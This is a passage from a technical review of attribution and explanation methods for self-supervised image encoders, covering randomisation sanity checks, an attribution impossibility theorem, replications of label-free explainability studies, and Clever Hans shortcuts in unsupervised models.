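The intervention matters because a network can reach the right label using features other than the expected ones. Le Lain, Cessateur and Lefèvre (2026), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained an encoder on spectra of the aurora and then fine-tuned it as a classifier. Experts assign one of the labels by looking at a nitrogen band at 470.9 nanometres. Integrated Gradients gave that band 16.7% of the positive attribution for the label and another nitrogen band, at 427.8 nanometres, 18.2%. The ratio between the two bands hardly varies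 across the spectra with this label, so a classifier could use either. Anyone who took the experts' rule as the right answer would have counted the attribution to the second band as an error. Erasing each band in turn would show whether the classifier uses both.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that works on ordinary images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomized image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output layer toward the input, and recomputed the maps at each step.

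Randomizing the network changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, gave nearly the same map even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images that closely resemble some of the maps. A map can therefore look convincing and contain almost no information about the network.

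Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score changed little. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because each score includes the factor $x_i-\bar x_i$, which depends on the picture and not on the weights.

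A second test trains a new classifier on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them. An encoder trained without labels has no labels to shuffle, but one that normally learns from pairs of views of the same picture could instead be trained on pairs of views from unrelated pictures.

### What a random encoder's map should look like

For embeddings, including the signs doesn't help Integrated Gradients in the same way. Consider a linear encoder $f(x)=Wx$ with $h$ outputs and independent random weights of mean 0 and variance $1/h$. With a black baseline, the label-free score of pixel $i$ is

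$$b_i=x_i\,(W^{\top}Wx)_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[b_i]=x_i^2$$

On average, the map of a random encoder is the squared brightness of the picture, because $W^{\top}W$ averages to the identity matrix. The encoder's weights enter the calculation twice, through $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, so their signs cancel, whereas a random classifier's weights enter its scores only once, which makes positive and negative signs equally likely. If the picture has many more pixels than the embedding has coordinates, single pixels scatter widely around this average, but averages over patches scatter much less.

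RELAX gives a similar result. A random linear map with enough outputs roughly preserves angles, so for a mask of zeros and ones, the similarity between the embeddings of the masked and full images is close to the square root of the share of squared brightness that stays visible. RELAX therefore marks the bright regions, correctly, because they determine the embedding.

The correct map of a random encoder need not look like noise. For a picture of a white dog on a dark lawn, the correct map of a trained encoder that depends on the dog could look much like that of a random linear encoder. Pictures of a dark object on a bright background make a better test, since the two maps should then differ.

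### Disputes about the randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found that the randomisation test conflicts with tests that hide pixels. On three classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradients and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but much better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches.

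One reason is that the test rewards noise. It often compares maps by structural similarity, which for two patches $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C=0.01$, two maps of independent noise get 0.005, and two maps with a correlation of 0.5 get 0.50. Lower counts as better, so a method that draws a new random map every time passes almost perfectly.

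The other reason is that correct maps may have to stay partly the same when weights are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it. The correct score of pixel 4 would remain zero however many random layers were added on top of the four-pixel encoder. Binder and colleagues saw this in a network whose upper layers they had randomised, where a lake and a lawn were irrelevant both before and after. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, which carry part of the signal past the random weights.

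The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, plain and guided backpropagation both pass once the task has a known answer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn. Even so, researchers have applied the test beyond classifiers, for example to object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023).

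Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, to reduce the effect of noise in the map. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The second repair randomises the whole network at once and measures complexity instead of similarity. With $e$ for the original map, $\hat e$ for the map of the random network and $\xi$ for the entropy of the histogram of a map's values, the score is

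$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive score counts as a pass. REPEAT's uncertainty maps passed this test and RELAX's failed. But a histogram ignores where the values are, so if randomisation moved every value of a map to a different place, the score would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. A random encoder's map can also be simple. For a white square on black, the correct map of a random linear encoder has roughly two levels.

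The randomisation test works best for catching methods that ignore the network. A map that doesn't change at all under full randomisation is a reason to distrust the method. How much a good map should change depends on the network, so the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods.

### The untrained encoder as a control

Random weights also help show how much of a result comes from training. Le Lain and colleagues trained their encoder on 223,065 unlabelled spectra by hiding parts of each spectrum and having the network fill them in. They then fitted a linear regression to predict five ratios of line intensities, which physicists use to diagnose the incoming particles, from the frozen embedding. On average, the regression explained 91% of the variation in these ratios ($R^2 = 0.91$).

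The same regression on an untrained encoder with the same architecture reached 0.77, so most of the 0.91 was available from random weights and can't be credited to physics learned in training. Training still helped, reducing the unexplained part from 0.23 to 0.09. On the hardest ratio, which is nearly constant in nature, the scores were 0.72 with training and 0.41 without.

The control can also show that a pretrained model's embeddings are worse than an untrained encoder's. A linear classifier had a mean average precision of 0.816 on the untrained encoder's embeddings and 0.789 on those of SpectraFM, a published model trained on infrared spectra of stars. Without the control, 0.789 would have suggested that SpectraFM transfers reasonably well from stars to the aurora.

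These experiments measure what an embedding contains, not whether a mask is right, but the same subtraction works for masks. Suppose RELAX maps have a relevance rank of 0.71 for a trained encoder and 0.62 for an untrained one, and an even map scores 0.45 (invented numbers). The trained encoder's maps score 0.26 higher than the even map, but only 0.09 of that reflects anything the encoder learned. The other 0.17 comes from the architecture and from the tendency of objects to stand out from their background.

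### Swapping the masks of trained generators

A mask generator such as NEM-U's can pass the randomisation test for the wrong reason. Its decoder takes the encoder's features as input, so randomising the encoder's weights gives it features unlike those it was trained on, and the mask will almost certainly change. The output of an object detector built on the same features would change too. A proper test requires training a new generator for the random encoder and comparing the two generators' masks.

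Even that leaves a worry. If most encoders depend on objects most of the time, a generator could reach a low loss by learning to outline objects in general, without responding to anything specific to its own encoder. To find out, one can train generators for two encoders, A and B, and test each set of masks on both, with the masks cut to the same area. The similarities of the kept parts might look like this (invented numbers):

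| Masks made for | Tested on encoder A | Tested on encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Encoder B | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The comparison has to be made within each column, because one encoder may be less affected by masking than the other. Each encoder's own masks score higher, by 0.08 and 0.09. If both generators only outlined objects, the two rows would be about equal. The similarities that Møller and colleagues published for NEM-U can't show whether the generators do more than outline objects, because they pair each generator only with its own encoder.

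Equal rows wouldn't prove that the generators are wrong, since A and B might depend on the same regions. The half-blanked encoder removes this ambiguity. Let A be a trained network that receives only the left half of each picture, and B the same network receiving only the right half. A's generator should then mark nothing on the right, even if the only object is there. The generator must receive features of the whole picture, because otherwise it couldn't detect the object on the right and would pass the test automatically.

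### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

The zero score of pixel 3 came from the choice of explanation target. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some failures remain whatever the target. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own.

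The user in the theorem sees only the scores for one input $x$ and wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ changes by at most $\delta$. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond this neighbourhood, and the baseline sometimes falls there. A black baseline normally satisfies this, unless the pixel is nearly black.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It contains every function that has the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

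Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can tell two candidate behaviours apart better than guessing. Such a rule's sensitivity and specificity, meaning its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours, add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

A one-pixel encoder with one output shows why. Suppose the pixel has the value 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at 0.5. The label-free score is then 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, whatever the output does in between. The output could rise steadily through 0.5, it could have levelled off at a pixel value of 0.3, so that small changes in brightness have no effect, or it could have peaked at an output of 2 and be falling.

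Does the theorem cover label-free scores in general? The explained function is $g_x(x')=\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle$, so the second assumption must hold for the functions $g_x$ that encoders can produce. One restriction is obvious: $g_x(x)$ is a squared length and can't be negative. It turns out to be the only one. Take any function $k$ with $k(x)>0$, and let the encoder output $k(x')/\sqrt{k(x)}$ in its first coordinate and zero in the others. Then

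$$g_x(x')=\frac{k(x)}{\sqrt{k(x)}}\cdot\frac{k(x')}{\sqrt{k(x)}}=k(x')$$

If $k$ is piecewise linear, so is the encoder. Encoders that can compute any piecewise linear function can therefore produce every target that is positive at $x$, and the theorem applies to any two behaviours that are positive there, including rising versus falling and changing versus constant. The label-free completeness that Crabbé and van der Schaar prove does not exempt a method from the theorem, since completeness is one of the theorem's conditions.

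The proof doesn't apply to every encoder. If all coordinates are at least zero, $g_x$ can't be negative anywhere, and if every embedding has length 1, $g_x$ can't exceed its value at $x$. Either restriction violates the second assumption. The example of the three one-pixel encoders above still applies under the first restriction, because their outputs can all be zero or more. The theorem doesn't cover RELAX or NEM-U because their scores aren't complete.

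Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of several tabular and image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature raises the output and whether the output responds to the feature at all. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images. The image tests changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, so they don't show how well the scores predict the effect of hiding a whole patch.

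The plain gradient provably detects sufficiently small effects on one output. This is little help for embeddings, because neither cosine similarity nor the inner product has a useful gradient at $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues favour asking a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For an embedding, that means hiding the patch and measuring how much the embedding changes.

Other impossibility results rest on different conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that if features are correlated, scores for single features fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed. This favours methods that select regions over those that score pixels. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under strong correlation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The conflict arises when equally good models rely on different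 features, so it matters more to someone who keeps retraining an encoder than to someone explaining a single frozen one.

### Testing the evaluation measures

Evaluation measures can be wrong too. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the plain gradient ranks first or last among three methods, depending on the measure. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks that a measure hardly reacts to a tiny change in the picture or the network's weights, but reacts strongly to a change large enough to alter the predicted class.

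Each check has two parts. The first is a statistical test of whether the scores before and after the change follow the same distribution. The second concerns order. The explanation methods should keep their ranks after a small change, and the scores should get worse after a large one. The final score is the average of the four parts. The table averages the published ImageNet results over changes to the picture and changes to the weights. The last two rows, calculated here, give the scores that useless measures would get.

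| Measure | Small change, same scores | Large change, different scores | Small change, same ranks | Large change, worse scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (a deletion test) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Relevance mass | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
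| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same number every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the total importance of randomly chosen pixels with the effect of replacing them. Its results are almost the same as a random number generator's, so it seems to measure very little on ImageNet. The pointing game's results are closer to those of a measure that never changes, partly because it records only hits and misses, and a tie counts against it in the fourth part. But its results also fit the objection that a localisation score needn't depend on the network at all.

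This approach is limited because, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge, it tests whether a measure is consistent, not whether it measures the right thing. Weight randomisation scores high because it is fairly consistent, even though it rewards noise. The published experiments also cover only classifiers. An encoder has no predicted class, so one would have to define small and large changes by how far the embedding moves.

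Hand-built encoders make it possible to test what MetaQuantus can't. For the four-pixel encoder, the ranking 1, 2, 4, 3 is wrong because it puts pixel 4, which the encoder doesn't read, above pixel 3, which it does. The deletion test gives this ranking the same score as 1, 2, 3, 4, because the similarity is already zero once pixels 1 and 2 are deleted. The insertion test gives the two rankings different scores, because inserting the first three pixels restores the full embedding (a similarity of 1) with the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, but only reaches a similarity of 0.707 with 1, 2, 4, 3.

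## What explanations have shown about encoders

### Training methods compared on single pictures

Some studies compare encoders by mapping the same photograph for each one. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' photographs of birds and elephants, the RELAX map for SwAV spreads over several animals, while the map for SimCLR gives little weight to the smaller ones. In Møller and colleagues' NEM-U masks for a VOC photograph of animals, the mask for the encoder trained with labels covers the ears and face, while DINO's covers every animal completely. The masks for SwAV and SimCLR include the animals and some background, and Møller and colleagues describe SwAV as the more focused of the two.

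Such pictures can only suggest a difference. A small elephant may score low in SimCLR's RELAX map because the embedding doesn't depend on it at all, or because the large elephant beside it supplies the same information. Hiding each elephant alone and then both together would distinguish the two cases.

### Which differences hold up in the measurements

Møller and colleagues published localisation scores that allow a broader comparison of encoders than the one they made. They scored six explanation methods on two image datasets with two measures, relevance rank and relevance mass, which gives 24 comparisons between any two encoders.

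DINO's maps fit the annotated objects better than SwAV's and SimCLR's in all 24 comparisons. On VOC, DINO's relevance mass exceeds SimCLR's by 0.030 to 0.065 for every method. The gradient methods also show DINO ahead, so the result doesn't depend on NEM-U's loss weights or RELAX's random masks. It is also consistent with the removal test, in which the part of the image outside the NEM-U mask preserved DINO's embedding much less well than SwAV's or SimCLR's.

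This difference could come from the training method or from the architecture, because the DINO encoder in the study is a vision transformer, while the SwAV and SimCLR encoders are convolutional networks. To tell which, one would need to run the same tests on a transformer trained with SimCLR or a convolutional network trained with DINO.

The claim that SwAV is more focused than SimCLR has much weaker support. SwAV's maps fit the objects better than SimCLR's in only 8 of the 24 comparisons, and of NEM-U's own four scores, two are better for SwAV and two for SimCLR.

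The "ears and face" observation has some indirect support. On VOC, the NEM-U masks for the encoder trained with labels have a higher relevance mass than DINO's (0.823 against 0.749) but a lower relevance rank (0.691 against 0.738), and they are more concentrated. Masks that mark part of each object and little else would produce this pattern. On COCO, however, the masks for the encoder trained with labels score slightly higher on both measures. RELAX doesn't show the pattern either, since its maps for DINO have the higher relevance mass and are slightly more concentrated. A box around a whole animal can't show whether a mask covers the face more than the legs, so the only evidence for faces is still a single picture. Testing this properly would require photographs with heads and bodies outlined separately.

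### Four replications of one paper

The label-free experiments of Crabbé and van der Schaar have had far more scrutiny than anything else in this field. The ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022 published replications of machine learning papers in the journal *ReScience C*. Sinha (2023) counts 45 accepted reports from 74 submissions, and four of those reports concern this one paper:

- Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, added larger photographs, news texts and a citation graph.
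- Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, added another autoencoder and a second attribution method.
- Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, tested five claims, found the results reproducible and added further datasets.
- Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study*, published the remaining report.

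Pariza et al., Langezaal et al. and Papp et al. all worked from the original code. Their agreement shows that the published code gives the published results and that those results didn't come from one lucky run. It can't reveal a flaw in an experiment's design, because each team would have copied the flaw.

### The removal test, repeated

Crabbé and van der Schaar's first claim is that hiding the highest-scoring features moves the embedding further than hiding random ones. Pariza et al. and Langezaal et al. both confirmed this for the handwritten digits and the heartbeats, and Integrated Gradients again outperformed the other methods.

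Both replication teams had more trouble with SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Pariza and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage over random pixels. Langezaal and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP still beat random pixels, but only the Integrated Gradients curve closely matched the shape of the original. When both teams asked, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested that the SimCLR networks had ended up with different weights. That may be right, but then the result holds only for some training runs of SimCLR, and the three studies don't show how often. Random pixels may also be a harder baseline to beat on photographs than on the mostly black digits.

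In an appendix, Pariza and colleagues repeated the digit test with an inverted fill, which turns black pixels white and white pixels black. None of the expected trends appeared, and the embedding stopped moving after about 10% of the pixels had changed. They attribute this to saturated gradients. But the fill alone could explain much of it, because inverting a random background pixel adds ink, so random changes also ruin the digit quickly. The original result for digits probably depended a good deal on the black fill.

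Pariza and colleagues also tested the claim on two new kinds of data. It held for an autoencoder that compresses 64-by-64-pixel photographs to 16 numbers, but failed for an encoder of the Cora graph, which links 2,708 academic papers by 5,429 citations. In the Cora test, they hid a paper by cutting its links. The attribution methods did not reliably beat a random choice of papers, and Integrated Gradients was no longer the best method.

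They again attribute this to saturation, made worse because a link is either present or absent. That explanation is slightly odd for Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path so that a flat region at the end doesn't matter. The problem may instead be the path, because halfway along it every citation is half present, and the encoder never saw such a graph in training.

### Do different training tasks give different maps?

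Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on handwritten digits, one to reproduce the picture, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts. They also trained a classifier with labels and took the embedding from the layer before its output. For each test picture, they computed label-free Gradient SHAP maps for all four encoders and correlated the maps pixel by pixel. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.44.

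A second comparison used example importance, which scores training pictures instead of pixels. One version gives weight only to the training pictures whose embeddings are nearest to the test picture's. Between encoders, these scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.12.

The replications agree closely with both sets of numbers. The table gives averages calculated from the published correlations.

| Study and attribution method | Maps, two autoencoders | Maps, autoencoder and classifier | Neighbours, two autoencoders | Neighbours, autoencoder and classifier |
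|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar, Gradient SHAP | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pariza and colleagues, Gradient SHAP | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Langezaal and colleagues, Gradient SHAP | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Langezaal and colleagues, Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.38 | | |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders trained on different tasks don't learn interchangeable representations. They add that two encoders agree about as closely as the eye movements of two people looking at the same picture.

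What does a correlation of 0.4 mean here, though? Every map of a digit has scores near zero on the black background, because Gradient SHAP multiplies by the difference from the baseline. Suppose ink covers a share $q$ of the picture, and the scores on the ink have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If two encoders' scores are completely unrelated within the ink, the correlation over the whole picture is still

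$$r=\frac{(1-q)\,\mu^2}{(1-q)\,\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $q=0.2$ and $\sigma=\mu$, this gives 0.44. Two maps can therefore reach the top of the published range merely because both are concentrated on the ink. Correlating only the ink pixels would remove this effect.

The tables also lack an upper reference value, which would be the correlation between maps from autoencoders trained on the same task from different starting weights. Those maps would not be identical either. A correlation of 0.4 between tasks would be a large drop if same-task maps correlated at 0.9, but the task would hardly matter if they correlated at 0.45. The original table and both replicated ones compare only different tasks, so the finding that tasks change the maps is reproducible but has no same-task control.

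A second conclusion is less secure because it seems to depend on the attribution method. Crabbé and van der Schaar infer from the Gradient SHAP maps that training with labels makes no special difference, since the classifier agrees with the autoencoders as well as they agree with each other. With Integrated Gradients, Langezaal and colleagues measured higher agreement among the autoencoders (0.45) than between the autoencoders and the classifier (0.38). This difference is only a hint, because the autoencoder figures vary by 0.05 to 0.07 between runs.

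Langezaal and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients is the better method because it gave higher correlations overall in the comparison (0.406 against 0.379) and took less computing time. The higher correlation doesn't support this, because a method that returned the brightness of each pixel would give every encoder the same map and a perfect correlation.

They also added a stacked capsule autoencoder, which describes a picture as a set of parts with positions. They write that its maps agree best with those of the autoencoder that fills in missing parts, perhaps because both have to deal with hidden pieces. But with Gradient SHAP, its maps agree slightly better with the classifier's (0.43 against 0.41), and with Integrated Gradients they agree equally well with both.

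The low correlations between neighbours also need a baseline. If two encoders each select ten equally weighted neighbours from 1,000 training pictures, 100 of each digit, and the neighbours always show the right digit but are otherwise random, the encoders share one neighbour in ten on average and the correlation is 0.09. The published values are compatible with encoders that agree on the digit but on hardly anything finer. In all three studies the classifier has the lower average, although the gap is about as large as the variation between runs.

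A separate test for example importance checks whether the highest-scoring training pictures have the same label as the test picture. They do so more often than the lowest-scoring ones. Langezaal and colleagues confirmed this, as did Pariza and colleagues, who extended it to larger photographs and news texts. Methods that compare embeddings usually did better than methods that estimate how removing a training example would change the loss. The loss-based methods are also slow, and one took 18 hours for 1,000 heartbeats. For methods based on nearest neighbours, though, the test result reflects the encoder more than the explanation, because the nearest pictures will have the right label if the encoder puts pictures of the same digit close together.

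### Coordinates that are supposed to have meanings

In most embeddings, the coordinates have no assigned meaning, but some autoencoders are designed to give each coordinate its own. A variational autoencoder encodes a picture as a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from values drawn at random using those means and spreads. Two variants, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, encourage the coordinates to vary independently, so that one might represent size and another position. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. A parameter called $\beta$ controls how strongly independence is encouraged.

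If each coordinate encoded a different property of the image, one might expect each to have a different map. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on the handwritten digits, with three coordinates, and on dSprites, a collection of simple computer-generated shapes, with six. They report training 20 networks of each type at $\beta$ = 1, 5 and 10, for a total of 120 per dataset. They then explained each coordinate separately and measured how strongly the maps of different coordinates correlated.

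Raising $\beta$ did not reliably make the maps less similar. As $\beta$ increased, the correlation between maps fell slightly for the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and rose for the shapes (0.43). Even the networks with the least similar maps were hard to interpret. One coordinate responded to a picture but not to a similar one, and another used the inside of one square but only the edges of the next.

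Crabbé and van der Schaar's explanation is that different properties can depend on the same pixels. A bar with its left edge at $a$ and its right edge at $b$ makes this concrete:

$$\text{position}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{width}=b-a$$

If one coordinate perfectly represents an object's horizontal position and another its width, both depend only on the object's left and right edges. Maps that show only the size of each effect will then mark the same places for both coordinates. Because the maps of a perfectly disentangled encoder can overlap completely, the correlation between maps is a poor measure of disentanglement. A better experiment for dSprites would vary one known property at a time and record which coordinates change.

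This argument has a gap, because raising the training setting $\beta$ does not guarantee that the coordinates became more disentangled. A program draws the shapes from known sizes and positions, so one could measure disentanglement directly and compare the result with the maps.

The replications support the negative claim more than the particular trends. Pariza and colleagues and Papp and colleagues confirmed that a higher $\beta$ doesn't make the maps reliably more distinct. Langezaal and colleagues found that the correlation mostly rose with $\beta$, except for the TC-VAE on digits. But their plots differed considerably from the originals, and they doubt that the plots support a specific conclusion. They trained only five networks per setting to save time. The original paper reports 20, although its released code also used five. Crabbé and van der Schaar told them that these networks are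 very unstable between runs.

Pariza and colleagues then changed the training. They added a penalty on differences between the scores $\phi$ of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth maps:

$$\Omega=\sum_{i,j}|\phi_{i+1,j}-\phi_{i,j}|+|\phi_{i,j+1}-\phi_{i,j}|$$

With this penalty, the maps of different coordinates did become less correlated as $\beta$ rose, at all four penalty strengths that Pariza and colleagues tried. In one network, one coordinate responded mostly to the lower right of a 6 and another to its top and left. They conclude that the original claim doesn't generalise and that interpretation "is not hard anymore".

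The first half of that is fair, and Crabbé and van der Schaar had suggested such penalties as future work, but the second half goes too far. Knowing that a coordinate responds to the lower right of a 6 does not give the coordinate a meaning. The experiment also used only the digits, where the original trend was already slightly downward and nobody knows the true underlying properties. An encoder can also lower the penalty by making all its scores smaller, without smoothing anything. The result shows that coordinates can be trained to use separate regions, but not that they do so without such training.

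### Clustering, retrieval and hand-designed features

Outside these comparisons, researchers have mostly used explanations to inspect individual systems. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied RELAX to a network that clusters objects using two pictures of each one. Because each picture gets its own random masks, the maps can show whether the shared embedding depends on both. If the embedding ignored the second picture, every pixel in that picture would score close to the average similarity. One could check this by swapping in the second picture of a different object and seeing whether the cluster changes.

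RELAX also explains histograms of oriented gradients, which count edges by direction in small cells of the picture. This is a useful check because the formula is public. A flat patch of sky has no edges and adds nothing to the counts, so there is a right answer to compare the explanation map with. Masking can still interfere, since a hard-edged mask over flat sky creates an edge. RELAX's masks fade gradually, which should weaken these false edges.

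Møller and colleagues list applications of RELAX in medicine and social science, including a 2023 study by Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues of an encoder for CT scans of the liver. The encoder learns without labels and is meant for retrieving scans similar to a given one. A RELAX map would show a radiologist what explains the given scan's embedding, but not why a particular other scan was retrieved. An explanation of the retrieval should target the similarity between the two scans.

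Retrieval also allows an unusually direct check of the map. A researcher can hide the region it marks, rerun the search and count how many of the first ten results remain, then repeat the test with an equally large region elsewhere. If, in a made-up example, nine of the ten results remain after hiding the liver but only two remain after hiding the edge of the body, the system is matching patients by their outline, whatever region the map marks.

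### Shortcuts in unsupervised models

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* reports that models trained without labels widely suffer from the Clever Hans effect, which means they get the right answer for the wrong reason. This is probably the most consequential discovery that explanations of embeddings have produced so far. Machine learning researchers named the effect after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people around him.

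The study covers popular image encoders and anomaly-detection models, which learn what normal pictures look like and flag the rest. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the researchers work, the models often produced embeddings that supported correct predictions only because of artefacts in the data. The researchers found this with methods built on layer-wise relevance propagation, not with masks. These methods include BiLRP, which scores pairs of features.

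A toy encoder shows how this can happen. Suppose a chest scan has a printed mark $m$, which is 1 for one hospital and −1 for another, and a disease status $d$, which is 1 or −1. The encoder outputs $(3m,\,d)$, so the similarity of two scans is

$$\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle=9\,mm'+dd'$$

Two scans have a similarity of 8 if they have the same mark but different disease status, and −8 if they have the same status but different marks. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital, a nearest-neighbour search will appear to recognise the disease. Pair scores reveal the problem because they assign 9 to the link between the marks and 1 to the link between the lungs.

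A mask would also have given a warning. For a scan with embedding (3, 1), hiding the mark gives a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the original embedding, while hiding the lungs gives 0.95. The mask shows that the mark matters to this one embedding, but the pair scores also show that the mark makes the two scans similar, which is what matters for search or clustering.

BIFOLD points out that ordinary benchmarks don't detect the flaw. For example, suppose a model built on the encoder is right for 95% of scans from one hospital and 60% from the other. Its accuracy is 91.5% if 90% of the test scans come from the first hospital, but 77.5% if the two hospitals contribute equally.

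The study tested for this kind of loss and did not rely on maps alone. In experiments with medical and industrial inspection data, later models performed significantly worse when the data shifted in plausible ways or the balance between subgroups changed. This is stronger evidence than a localisation score because the prediction could have failed. The precise cause remains somewhat uncertain, since scans from a new hospital differ in more than their printed marks. Changing only the suspected cue, as with a planted cue, would settle this for a particular model.

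*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* traces the effect mainly to the models' inductive biases, meaning their built-in tendencies to favour some features over others. This fits the colour shortcut in SimCLR, where the training task rewarded an unhelpful feature. It also suggests that cleaning the labels of a later task won't be enough to remove the effect, because the bias is already in the embedding.

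How much damage a shortcut does depends on what people build on the encoder. The toy encoder still contains the disease status in its second coordinate. A classifier trained on scans where the mark and the disease are unrelated would learn to use that coordinate and ignore the mark. Nearest-neighbour search and clustering have no labels to correct them, so they would still sort patients by hospital. BIFOLD warns that the effect can spread to every specialised model built on a flawed encoder. This is possible but not inevitable, and it is most worrying for uses that never involve labels.
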